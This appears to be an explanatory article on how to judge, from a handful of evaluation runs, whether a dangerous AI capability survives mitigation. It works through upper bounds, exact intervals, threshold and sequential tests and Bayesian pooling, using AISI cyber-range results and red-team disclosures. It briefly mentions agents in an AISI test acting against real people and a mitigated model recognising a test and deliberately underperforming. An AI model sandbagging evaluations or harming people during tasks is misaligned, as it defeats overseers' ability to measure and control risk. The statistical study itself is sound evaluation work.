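# Judging from a few evaluation runs whether a dangerous capability persists after mitigation

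## The question and the terms it needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or planning the production of a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. Developers who find such a capability usually respond with a mitigation, such as training the model to refuse, trying to erase the relevant knowledge (called unlearning), or adding filters that block hazardous requests and answers. The developer or an outside body then tests the model again, and someone has to judge from the results whether the capability remains. That judgment often rests on ten or twenty attempts, and specialists disagree about how much these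 can show.

### How a test works

A task is a job with a definite end that the model either reaches or doesn't. The evaluator gives the model an objective, some tools, and a closed computer environment. Software called a scaffold passes the model's output to the tools and the results back to the model. The model works until it succeeds, stops, or uses up its budget, which may limit steps, time, money, or tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). One complete attempt is called a run, and the evaluator scores it as a success or a failure.

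The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several such tests. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one from April 2026, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs. That share is an estimate of the success rate, the share of runs that would succeed if AISI repeated the test indefinitely under the same conditions. Pass-or-fail scoring leaves out partial progress. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten runs, and about 18 on average in the failed runs.

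To find out what a mitigation did, evaluators need a version of the model without it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and, ideally, shows everything it is able to do. A post-mitigation model has gone through safety training or sits behind filters. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so a pre-mitigation version may never have existed during development. In that case the company has to build one, called a "helpful-only" model, and the quality of the baseline depends on how well it is built.

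### Why there are so few runs

The most obvious reason is that each run can take a long time. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than the one above. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut one other GPT-6 Astra run short. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At GPT-6 Astra's median time, twelve consecutive runs would take about three weeks.

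They would also cost about $5,000, which is little for a large laboratory, so the price of one test cannot explain why so few runs are done. A full programme is expensive because it needs many tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers experiments AISI ran with the security company Irregular, puts the average run at around $10 under a cap of 50 million tokens and attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats. A hypothetical programme of 50 tasks, two versions of the model, two budgets and ten repeats would need 2,000 runs, which would cost $20,000 at $10 each and more than $850,000 at $429.

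Specialists and volunteers are scarcer than computing time. A program can check whether a model reached the goal in a hacking test, but a specialist has to read a written laboratory protocol. Some studies also measure what volunteers achieve with a model's help, and CSIS mentions a laboratory trial of this kind with 153 participants. Differences between volunteers add variation to the results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites a study of biological attack planning in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was.

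Access is also limited. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly test post-mitigation models through the developer's public interface, probably because they cannot get the unmitigated versions. Time before release may be shrinking. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The tests are also hazardous. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most evaluation activity could resume.

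The few runs available may also be unevenly spread across settings. In the 32-step test, AISI gave three older models 15 runs each with up to 10 million tokens but only 5 each with up to 100 million, so the setting most likely to reveal a late success had a third as many runs. Samples can be too small even in larger exercises. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one with 156 tasks for each pairing of model and language, where a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Its organisers considered the sample too small for firm statistical findings.

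### What "the capability persists" can mean

The claim that a capability persists can mean three different things, and evaluators who use different meanings will disagree even when they accept the same results.

Saying that a capability persists can mean that the model can still do the task when someone competently tries to get it to. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, better tools, bigger budgets, and sometimes additional training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model that refuses a task has failed to perform it but may still have the capability.

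It can also mean that the model still does the hazardous thing in ordinary use. A model's propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances when nobody pushes it to its limit. In practice, models with similar capabilities can differ in propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity for unsafe choices with their standing on a public leaderboard of general ability and found little connection. Each score was an average over three passes through the benchmark, so few repeats are common here too. Bowen and colleagues showed the difference more directly with models from 2024. They estimated hazardous chemical knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions that were mild enough for the models to answer, then put 39 openly dangerous questions to the same models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% for knowledge, but o1 complied with only 10 to 15% of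 the dangerous requests, and GPT-4o with about half. Thirty-nine questions are too few to rank models finely, but they are enough to show a gap this wide.

The claim may instead be about whether a hazardous request gets through the whole system, meaning the model together with the filters and monitoring around it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes mitigations inside the model from those around it and assigns them different tests. Capability evaluations establish whether mitigations are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the safeguards, establishes whether they suffice. A developer can therefore accept that the model has the ability and still release it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk,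 and bases the case for release on the company's safeguards.

Which meaning matters depends on the threat. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the filters and train it further, which is what relearning tests imitate. A customer using a chat window faces the full system. The Zero Energy results apply to the thief's case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of ability in that simulation, but they do not show how often the public product would allow the same thing.

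### One attempt and many attempts

A success rate describes a single attempt, and someone who wants to misuse a model may not have to stop at one. Write p for the success rate and k for the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the model's chance of success on each attempt, is 1%, ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%, so an evaluator who makes ten runs will usually see no successes. Someone who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once, and with 300 attempts the chance is 95%. This model lacks the capability if capability is defined as reliable success, but has it in practice for someone who can easily retry many times.

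A common shortcut for estimating the chance of at least one success is to multiply k by p. The product is the expected number of successes, and it approximates that chance only when it is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortcut for a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each, and gets 1. The exact formula gives 63%. The paper also reports an experiment that put 313 harmful queries to five openly available, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the answers, and some of the rise may come from its mistakes, since it had 10,000 chances to make one on each query. One model looked safer than another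 on single answers but lost that lead after 1,000 samples per query.

Some attempts may be more likely to succeed than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query i its own probability p_i of producing the behavior, so the chance of at least one occurrence is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). A few unusually effective queries can then account for most of the risk, and a small evaluation may contain none of them.

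Researchers who study software agents call the at-least-once measure pass@k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends it as an optimistic bound alongside the single-attempt rate. For hazardous abilities, this bound is optimistic from the attacker's point of view. Irregular proposes a related figure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a 1% success rate means about $1,000 per success.

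An attacker may not get 300 attempts. Someone working on a private copy of a system can fail any number of times unnoticed, but on a defended network the first clumsy attempt may raise an alarm. AISI notes that its 32-step simulation had no penalty for raising alarms. The attempts may also not be independent. If the same missing piece of knowledge stops the model every time, 300 attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one.

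### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer finds that a model can carry out a hazardous task, applies a mitigation, and tests the model before and after with a standard step budget and with one ten times as large. The developer runs each version ten times at each budget, for 40 runs in all.

| Invented results | Standard step budget | Tenfold step budget | Both budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
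| Before mitigation | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| After mitigation | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |

The 20 runs after mitigation give different evidence for each meaning of "persists". The two successes under strong elicitation show that the mitigated model can still do the task, provided that the scoring was right. For ordinary use, the evidence is ten failures in ten runs, assuming that ordinary users stay within the standard budget. For the whole system, what the runs show depends on whether the developer had the filters switched on. If they were off, the runs don't show what the filters would have blocked.

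Someone summarizing the table in one line will probably rely on the bottom row. The larger step budget made no visible difference before the mitigation, but every success after it came from runs with that budget. A reader could conclude, perhaps too quickly, that the mitigation removed the capability under standard conditions but left some of it when the model has more steps to work with.

Specialists approach a conclusion like that in three ways. Some use the ten failures only to set an upper limit on the success rate, since they rule out high rates but not low ones. Others would fit one statistical model to all 40 runs, so that the other 30 also inform the estimate for the standard budget. A third group focuses more on the test conditions than on the number of runs, and asks whether the budget, tools and elicitation effort were enough to bring out the capability at all. A single institution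 can hold more than one of these views. AISI, in its work with Irregular, argues that evaluators need far larger budgets, because about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In the same post, it concedes that its samples are "too few to precisely estimate true success rates". There is no agreed procedure for weighing these considerations against each other, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of shared research aims, describes the science of evaluating capabilities and propensities as "not fully mature".

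## The view that a clean record only limits the success rate

On the most cautious reading, a small test shows only which success rates are implausible. In the invented example, the developer's mitigated model failed all ten attempts at the standard step budget. On this view, the developer has learned that the model no longer succeeds most of the time, but not whether it succeeds one time in ten, one time in a hundred, or never.

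The argument for this view is that it requires neither a theory of how the mitigation works nor a prior opinion of how likely it was to work. The view also suits the threat from attackers who can retry, since a model with a 20% success rate still fails ten runs in a row about 11% of the time.

### The upper bound from a clean record

As before, n independent runs with success rate p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

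(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the bound is 25.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for early medical trials, where a side effect may not appear in any of the few patients.

A simpler version works without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, set out for doctors. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975, and describes how drug regulators now require it for side effects that nobody saw in a trial.

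| Runs, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 75% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% | 55% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% | almost none |

The last four rows show the smallest tests that can put the bound below 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. This may be affordable for short, cheap tasks, since 2,995 runs at $10 each cost about $30,000. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra's runs had medians of 42.6 hours and $429. At those figures, 299 runs would cost about $128,000 and take seventeen months if AISI ran them one after another. AISI's older models had only five runs at the largest budget, and a clean record over five runs would be compatible with any success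 rate up to 45%.

The 95% confidence level means that an evaluator who always uses this formula will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this model's true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That claim would also require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. Evaluators can choose a different level, and at 99% the bound for ten clean runs rises to 36.9%.

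The same problem arises in surgery. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any of the series had lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which is the bound that a series of about 25 patients would give. Some of the surgeons had already recommended their technique as the method of choice, which Eypasch considered premature or even irresponsible based on a single series.

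A longer clean record lowers the upper bound on the success rate but never brings it to zero. In *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, Chang (2026) notes that no finite series of unbroken failures can justify declaring the probability of success to be zero, though it may tempt an analyst to do so.

### Exact intervals when some runs succeed

A record with a few successes also puts a lower bound on the success rate. The standard exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, calculates both bounds. For 2 successes in 20 runs, the lower bound is the rate at which two or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper bound is the rate at which two or fewer would. The interval runs from about 1.2% to 31.7%, so an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of almost one in three or about one in eighty.

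In AISI's earlier results, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, for which the method gives a success rate between 6.7% and 65.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so the formula for zero successes can be applied to its failures instead, which gives a lower bound of 77.9% on its success rate. Twelve runs are enough to show that this model usually succeeds, but they can't distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 99%.

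Reports should say whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided. The table above puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, because a rate can't fall below zero. Some software splits the error between both sides even for a clean record, which raises the upper bound for 0 successes in 10 runs from 25.9% to 30.8%.

The more familiar error bar comes from the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) from the observed share, s. With no successes, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. Taken literally, that interval would mean that ten failures prove success is impossible. The formula fails because it estimates the variation between runs from the sample itself, and ten identical results show no variation. It fails in the same way at 12 of 12. At 2 of 20 it gives an interval from −3.1% to 23.1%, whose lower limit is an impossible rate and whose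 upper limit is well below the exact one.

The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the approximation usually makes error bars far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. They recommend exact and Bayesian methods instead, and provide a small software library for the Bayesian ones.

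*A Maximum-Entropy Method to Estimate Discrete Distributions from Samples Ensuring Nonzero Probabilities* lists three conditions for the exact method: each trial has only two possible outcomes, the probability of success stays constant, and the trials are independent. The method is also conservative. Because successes come in whole numbers, the error rate usually can't equal exactly 5%, so the method keeps it at or below 5%, which makes the intervals somewhat wider than necessary.

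Even an exact interval can mislead if the evaluator counts the wrong thing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the document Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of them, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts had produced a harmful one. The interval therefore applies to the rate per prompt, while a user receives single responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published numbers. Kaur also reviewed nine such disclosures from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total, which a reader needs to calculate a bound.

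### Testing against a threshold

Deciding whether to release a model usually takes more than an interval. Someone has to set an acceptable success rate and judge whether the results show that the model is below it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns this into a formal test. The evaluator fixes a threshold p₀, makes n independent runs, and counts k successes. The test starts by assuming that the success rate is at or above the threshold. The evaluator rejects that assumption only if a model exactly at the threshold would have been unlikely to produce k or fewer successes, typically with a probability below 5%.

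When k is zero, this test and the upper bound are the same calculation. A model that succeeds on exactly 10% of runs has a 35% chance of no successes in ten runs, a 12% chance in twenty and a 4.7% chance in 29. With a threshold of 10%, 29 runs without a success are therefore enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold, but ten or twenty are not.

Most behavioral research starts by assuming that there is no effect, and a small study that finds nothing leaves that assumption in place. A developer could then "find no significant capability" simply by testing very little. Putting the burden of proof on the claim of safety prevents this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which deals with studies of how much a model helps people do harm, argues that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. It keeps the conventional starting assumption but asks for at least a 95%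 chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If a study finds no significant effect, the researchers should then test whether the effect lies within limits they fixed in advance. These requirements also prevent a small study from being taken as evidence of safety just because it found nothing.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published evaluation data and concluded that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. In the abstract on the ICML site, they don't name the evaluations or give the thresholds, so the strength of this finding is hard to judge from the abstract alone. If a policy document states no number, the analyst has to choose one, and some of the evaluations could have enough power at a looser threshold. The general finding is still credible, because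 no test of ten runs can support a threshold below 25.9%.

The power of this test is the chance that a model whose true rate is below the threshold will pass. The 29-run rule has limited power even when a mitigation has worked very well. A model with a true rate of 1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 25% chance of at least one success in 29 runs, so it passes only 75% of the time. Tightening the threshold doesn't help. Under the 299-run rule for a threshold of 1%, a model with a rate of 0.1% passes about 74% of the time.

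The remedy is to make more runs and allow a few successes. The following designs all have a threshold of 10%:

| Design | Passes if the true rate is 10% | Passes if it is 5% | Passes if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 runs, no success allowed | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 runs, at most one success | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 runs, at most two successes | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

The evaluator has to choose the design before the first run. Someone who plans 29 runs, sees a success in the twentieth, and then switches to the 46-run design has given the model a second way to pass and can no longer claim a 5% error rate. Retesting also raises the error rate. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10%, and its developer patches it after each failed test, up to four times, with patches that do nothing. The model has only a 4.7% chance of passing any one 29-run test, but a 21% chance of passing at least one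 of the five. Testing many capabilities at once causes the same problem, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include corrections for it.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed design wastes runs when the early results are decisive. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets the evaluator check the results after every run and stop once the evidence is strong enough. As Chang describes it, the test compares two exact hypotheses using the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

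In this example, a 10% success rate is unacceptable, a 1% rate is acceptable, and the allowed chance of error is 5% in each direction. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each failure has a probability of 0.90 under the unacceptable rate and 0.99 under the acceptable rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11. Each success has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, so it multiplies the ratio by 10. Under Wald's rule, we stop and conclude in favour of 10% when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and in favour of 1% when it falls to 1/19.

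From these numbers the course of the test follows:

- If every run fails, the ratio drops below 1/19 at the 31st run, and the model passes.
- If two runs succeed within the first 19, the ratio exceeds 19 and the model fails. Two successes in the first two runs would end the test immediately.
- If one run succeeds and all the others fail, the model needs 56 failures to pass, for a total of 57 runs.

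A fixed design with the same two error limits needs the 61 runs in the last row of the table above. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the sequential test would stop after about 40 runs on average, roughly a third fewer. This agrees with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

The sequential test costs less but can take longer. An evaluator with enough computers can start all 61 runs of a fixed design at once and have the results within days, even if each run takes 42.6 hours. A strictly sequential test of 31 such runs would take 55 days. Running them in batches saves some of the money and most of the time. The guarantees also apply only to the two rates in the hypotheses, 1% and 10%, and to rates outside that range. A model with a success rate of 4% could get either verdict, and neither would show that its rate is close to 1% or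 to 10%.

### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

The likelihood ratio can also measure how much evidence a clean record contains, and Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, builds a theory of safety testing on this. Kaur compares an unacceptable rate, p, with an acceptable rate that is some fraction r of it. In most of the examples r is one half, because developers often claim to have halved a harm. The likelihood ratio of n clean runs is then

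[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result is no evidence either way, and smaller values favour the acceptable rate. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the probability of the higher one at 44%. The change is small because a clean result was likely under both rates.

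Even small tests are more informative at higher rates. For a 10% success rate against 5%, ten clean runs give a likelihood ratio of 0.58 and twenty give 0.34. Starting from even odds, these results would lower the probability of the 10% rate to 37% and 25%, respectively. For 10% against 1%, twenty clean runs give a ratio of 0.15. How informative a clean record is therefore depends heavily on which rates the evaluator wants to tell apart.

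Kaur bases the required ratio on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the two hypotheses started out equally likely. Release then makes sense only if the ratio is 0.01 or less. With r at one half, reaching that ratio takes 86 clean trials if the unacceptable rate is 10%, 915 if it is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. Even 86 is several times what most long-running tests provide.

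A less demanding standard is to keep the chance that a model at the unacceptable rate produces a clean record below 5%. This is equivalent to the upper-bound test and needs 299 trials if the unacceptable rate is 1%. Kaur gave 298 in the first version of the paper, which leaves a 5.004% chance of a clean record, but the current version has 299. A model with a success rate of 0.1% would produce a clean record on the 520 prompts of AdvBench 59.4% of the time, so most models at that rate would pass.

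Kaur also asks when a single success is stronger evidence than a clean record. (Kaur calls it an observed failure, meaning a failure of the model's safety; here it is a run in which the hazardous task succeeds.) The answer depends on how common success is. When the unacceptable rate is high, at least one success is to be expected, and its absence is informative. When the rate is very low, a clean record is likely either way and carries almost no information, while one success roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate if r is one half. The two results carry equal weight at a rate of approximately

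ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

When r is one half, one success and a clean record are equally strong evidence at a rate of 0.133% for 520 trials, 3.5% for twenty and 6.9% for ten. Below that rate the success is stronger evidence, and above it the clean record is. At more than twice that rate, a single success can favour the lower of the two rates being compared. For example, one success in ten runs gives a ratio of 0.69 for 20% against 10%, which favours 10% because a model at 20% would usually have succeeded more often.

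All of this assumes the trials are approximately independent. Kaur notes that benchmark prompts often come from a small number of templates, so 520 of them carry less information than 520 independent ones, and the same may be true of repeated runs on one task. A human expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adjusting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires repeating the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

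The theory contains an argument that more than the number of runs matters. Kaur considers a testing campaign with an illustrative 90% chance of success against a dangerous model and 10% against an acceptable one. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Reaching that ratio with single prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the success rate per prompt were 0.1% for a dangerous model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. If a campaign succeeds equally often against dangerous and acceptable models, its failure is not evidence for either.

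Evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability, to learn how often a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model. The pre-mitigation model is an obvious candidate. In the invented example, it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs at the standard budget. If its true rate was 60% and the mitigation had done nothing, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about 1 in 10,000. The ten failures are therefore strong evidence against an unchanged capability but weak evidence against one that survives at a rate of 5%. Kaur points out that the control can mislead if the mitigated model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose, because the procedure would then be less effective against it than against the control.

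### Why one success settles a question that failures cannot

All of these calculations concern how often a model succeeds, which is a different question from whether it can succeed at all. One confirmed success on the hazardous task shows that the model can do it, however many other runs failed. But no number of failures can show that the model is unable to do it, because a sufficiently rare ability would produce the same record.

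Kaur puts this in terms of likelihood ratios. If a testing procedure mistakenly reports a success with probability ε, a reproduced success favours "capable" over "incapable" by a factor of 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 5% and grows as the checks improve. For the same two hypotheses, a clean record has a ratio close to 1 when the ability is rare, regardless of the number of runs. Kaur warns against dividing one of these ratios by a ratio from the earlier comparison of two rates, because they concern separate questions and the result would make a success look many times stronger than a clean record.

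A success needs checking because a scoring program can have a bug, the answer can leak into the test environment, or an automatic judge can misgrade an output. If each run has a 1% chance of a false success, a model without the capability has an 18% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in twenty runs. Reading the full record of the successful run, and repeating the run where possible, removes most of this risk.

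Even a confirmed success leaves the success rate almost as uncertain as before, since the exact interval for 1 success in 20 runs is 0.1% to 24.9%. In the invented example, the exact interval for the 2 successes in 10 runs at the tenfold budget is 2.5% to 55.6%, which is little help in estimating how much of the ability remains.

### Where the bound is too weak or too strong

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities at all. This is consistent with the upper bounds above, which limit the success rate only in the test that the evaluator ran. Twenty clean runs limit the success rate under the same prompts, tools and budget, but they don't limit what the model might do with better ones. More runs under the same conditions would not change that.

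Scoring errors can weaken the bound further. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a study reports no serious side effects from a drug, readers should ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. In a capability test, a scorer that misses half of all real successes doubles the bound, so ten runs without a detected success would be compatible with a true rate of up to 52%.

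The bound can also be far too pessimistic when used as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of some unobserved side effects. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" by using all available information.

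In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a mitigated model on 20 hazardous tasks, with ten runs each, and the model fails in all 200 runs. The 95% upper bound on the success rate for each task, taken alone, is 25.9%. A planner who treated these bounds as estimates would expect about 52 successes if the developer repeated the 200 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate across the 20 tasks is only about 1.5%. But one task could still have a much higher rate than the average, and ten runs on that task are too few to rule this out.

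## The view that runs should be pooled through a statistical model

An upper bound for one task ignores what the evaluator has learned from the others. Supporters of pooling argue that nobody has only ten isolated results, because there are also runs on other tasks, at other budgets, on the unmitigated version and often on earlier models. A statistical model can use all of these runs if the analyst specifies how they are related. It can also give a best estimate of the success rate and the probability that the rate is below 10%, neither of which a bound provides.

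The usual approach is Bayesian. Before looking at the results, the analyst assigns a plausibility to each possible success rate, and these plausibilities form the prior. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the results to give the posterior, which is how plausible each rate is given the runs.

### One rate and its prior

The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at the start. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary runs to the record, one success and one failure. After s successes in n runs, the mean of the posterior is

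(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 0 successes in 10 runs, the mean is 1/12, or 8.3%. The 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or 23.8%, a little below the exact bound of 25.9%. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that this particular model's success rate is below 23.8%. The exact bound does not support a statement of this kind. The range from 0 to 23.8% is called a credible interval.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items and found that credible intervals based on a uniform prior contained the true rate about as often as they should, even in the smallest samples. But in that experiment they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution, so the prior was correct by construction. A uniform prior is an odd choice for a mitigated model, because it assigns a 50% probability to the model still succeeding more than half the time.

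Other priors amount to other sets of imaginary runs. Here is what three of them make of the same ten failures, and of a hundred:

| Prior, as imaginary runs | Mean after 0 of 10 | 95% upper limit after 0 of 10 | Mean after 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 2 (uniform) | 8.3% | 23.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 success in 10 | 5.0% | 14.6% | 0.9% |
| 6 successes in 10 | 30.0% | 47.6% | 5.5% |

The last row might suit someone who expects mitigations to change nothing and bases the prior on the 6 successes in 10 runs before the mitigation. That prior has as much weight as the ten runs after the mitigation, so the estimate ends up halfway between 60% and zero. The main objection to Bayesian methods in small evaluations is that, with only ten runs, the prior can matter as much as the test.

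### Removed, or only rarer

None of these priors can lead to the conclusion that the capability is gone. They spread probability over a continuous range of rates, so a rate of exactly zero has zero probability before and after the test, however many runs fail. An analyst who wants to consider whether the capability was removed has to give a rate of zero its own prior probability.

In the simplest version there are two possibilities. Either the mitigation removed the capability and the success rate is zero, or the capability persists at some rate r. If both were equally likely before the test, the probability of removal after n failures is

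1 / (1 + (1 − r)^n)

If the analyst starts with a 50% probability that the mitigation removed the capability, ten failed runs raise it to 97% if a surviving capability would succeed in 30% of runs, 74% if it would succeed in 10%, and 53% if it would succeed in 1%. The result therefore depends on the success rate the analyst assumes, which is much of what the test was meant to find out. A developer who assumes a high rate will get a reassuring answer, because the calculation leaves out weaker surviving capabilities that ten runs would probably miss.

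The analyst can give r a prior instead of choosing a single value, but the result then depends on the prior. The probability of removal is 92% with a uniform prior for r and 68% with the prior equivalent to 1 success in 10 runs. The uniform prior favours removal, despite looking neutral, because it assumes that a surviving capability would probably appear at least once in ten runs.

Prior odds of 1:1 are also hard to defend in the invented example. The mitigated model succeeded twice with the tenfold step budget, so the mitigation didn't remove the capability altogether. This makes complete removal at the standard budget less plausible, and pooling the runs through a statistical model is a way to calculate how much less.

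### Partial pooling in the invented example

The mitigated model succeeded in 0 of 10 runs at the standard budget and 2 of 10 at the tenfold budget. An analyst who treats the two conditions as unrelated will estimate success rates of 0% and 20%. One who assumes that the budget makes no difference will estimate 10% for both. Partial pooling gives something in between. If m is the average rate across conditions and w is the number of imaginary runs that this average is worth, the estimate for a condition is

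(s + w × m) / (n + w)

With m at 10% and w at ten runs, the estimates are (0 + 1)/20 = 5% and (2 + 1)/20 = 15%. Each has moved halfway towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. The model makes this adjustment because extreme results in small samples are partly luck. If the developer repeated both sets of ten runs, the condition with no successes could only have the same number or more, and the gap between the two would probably narrow.

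Everything now depends on w. In principle the data set it: if conditions differ greatly, w should be small, and if they hardly differ, it should be large. With only two conditions, the data have almost nothing to say about this:

| Weight of the shared average | Standard budget | Tenfold budget | Probability of these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 runs | 1.7% | 18.3% | 4.4% |
| 10 runs | 5% | 15% | 6.6% |
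| Unlimited (one common rate) | 10% | 10% | 6.8% |

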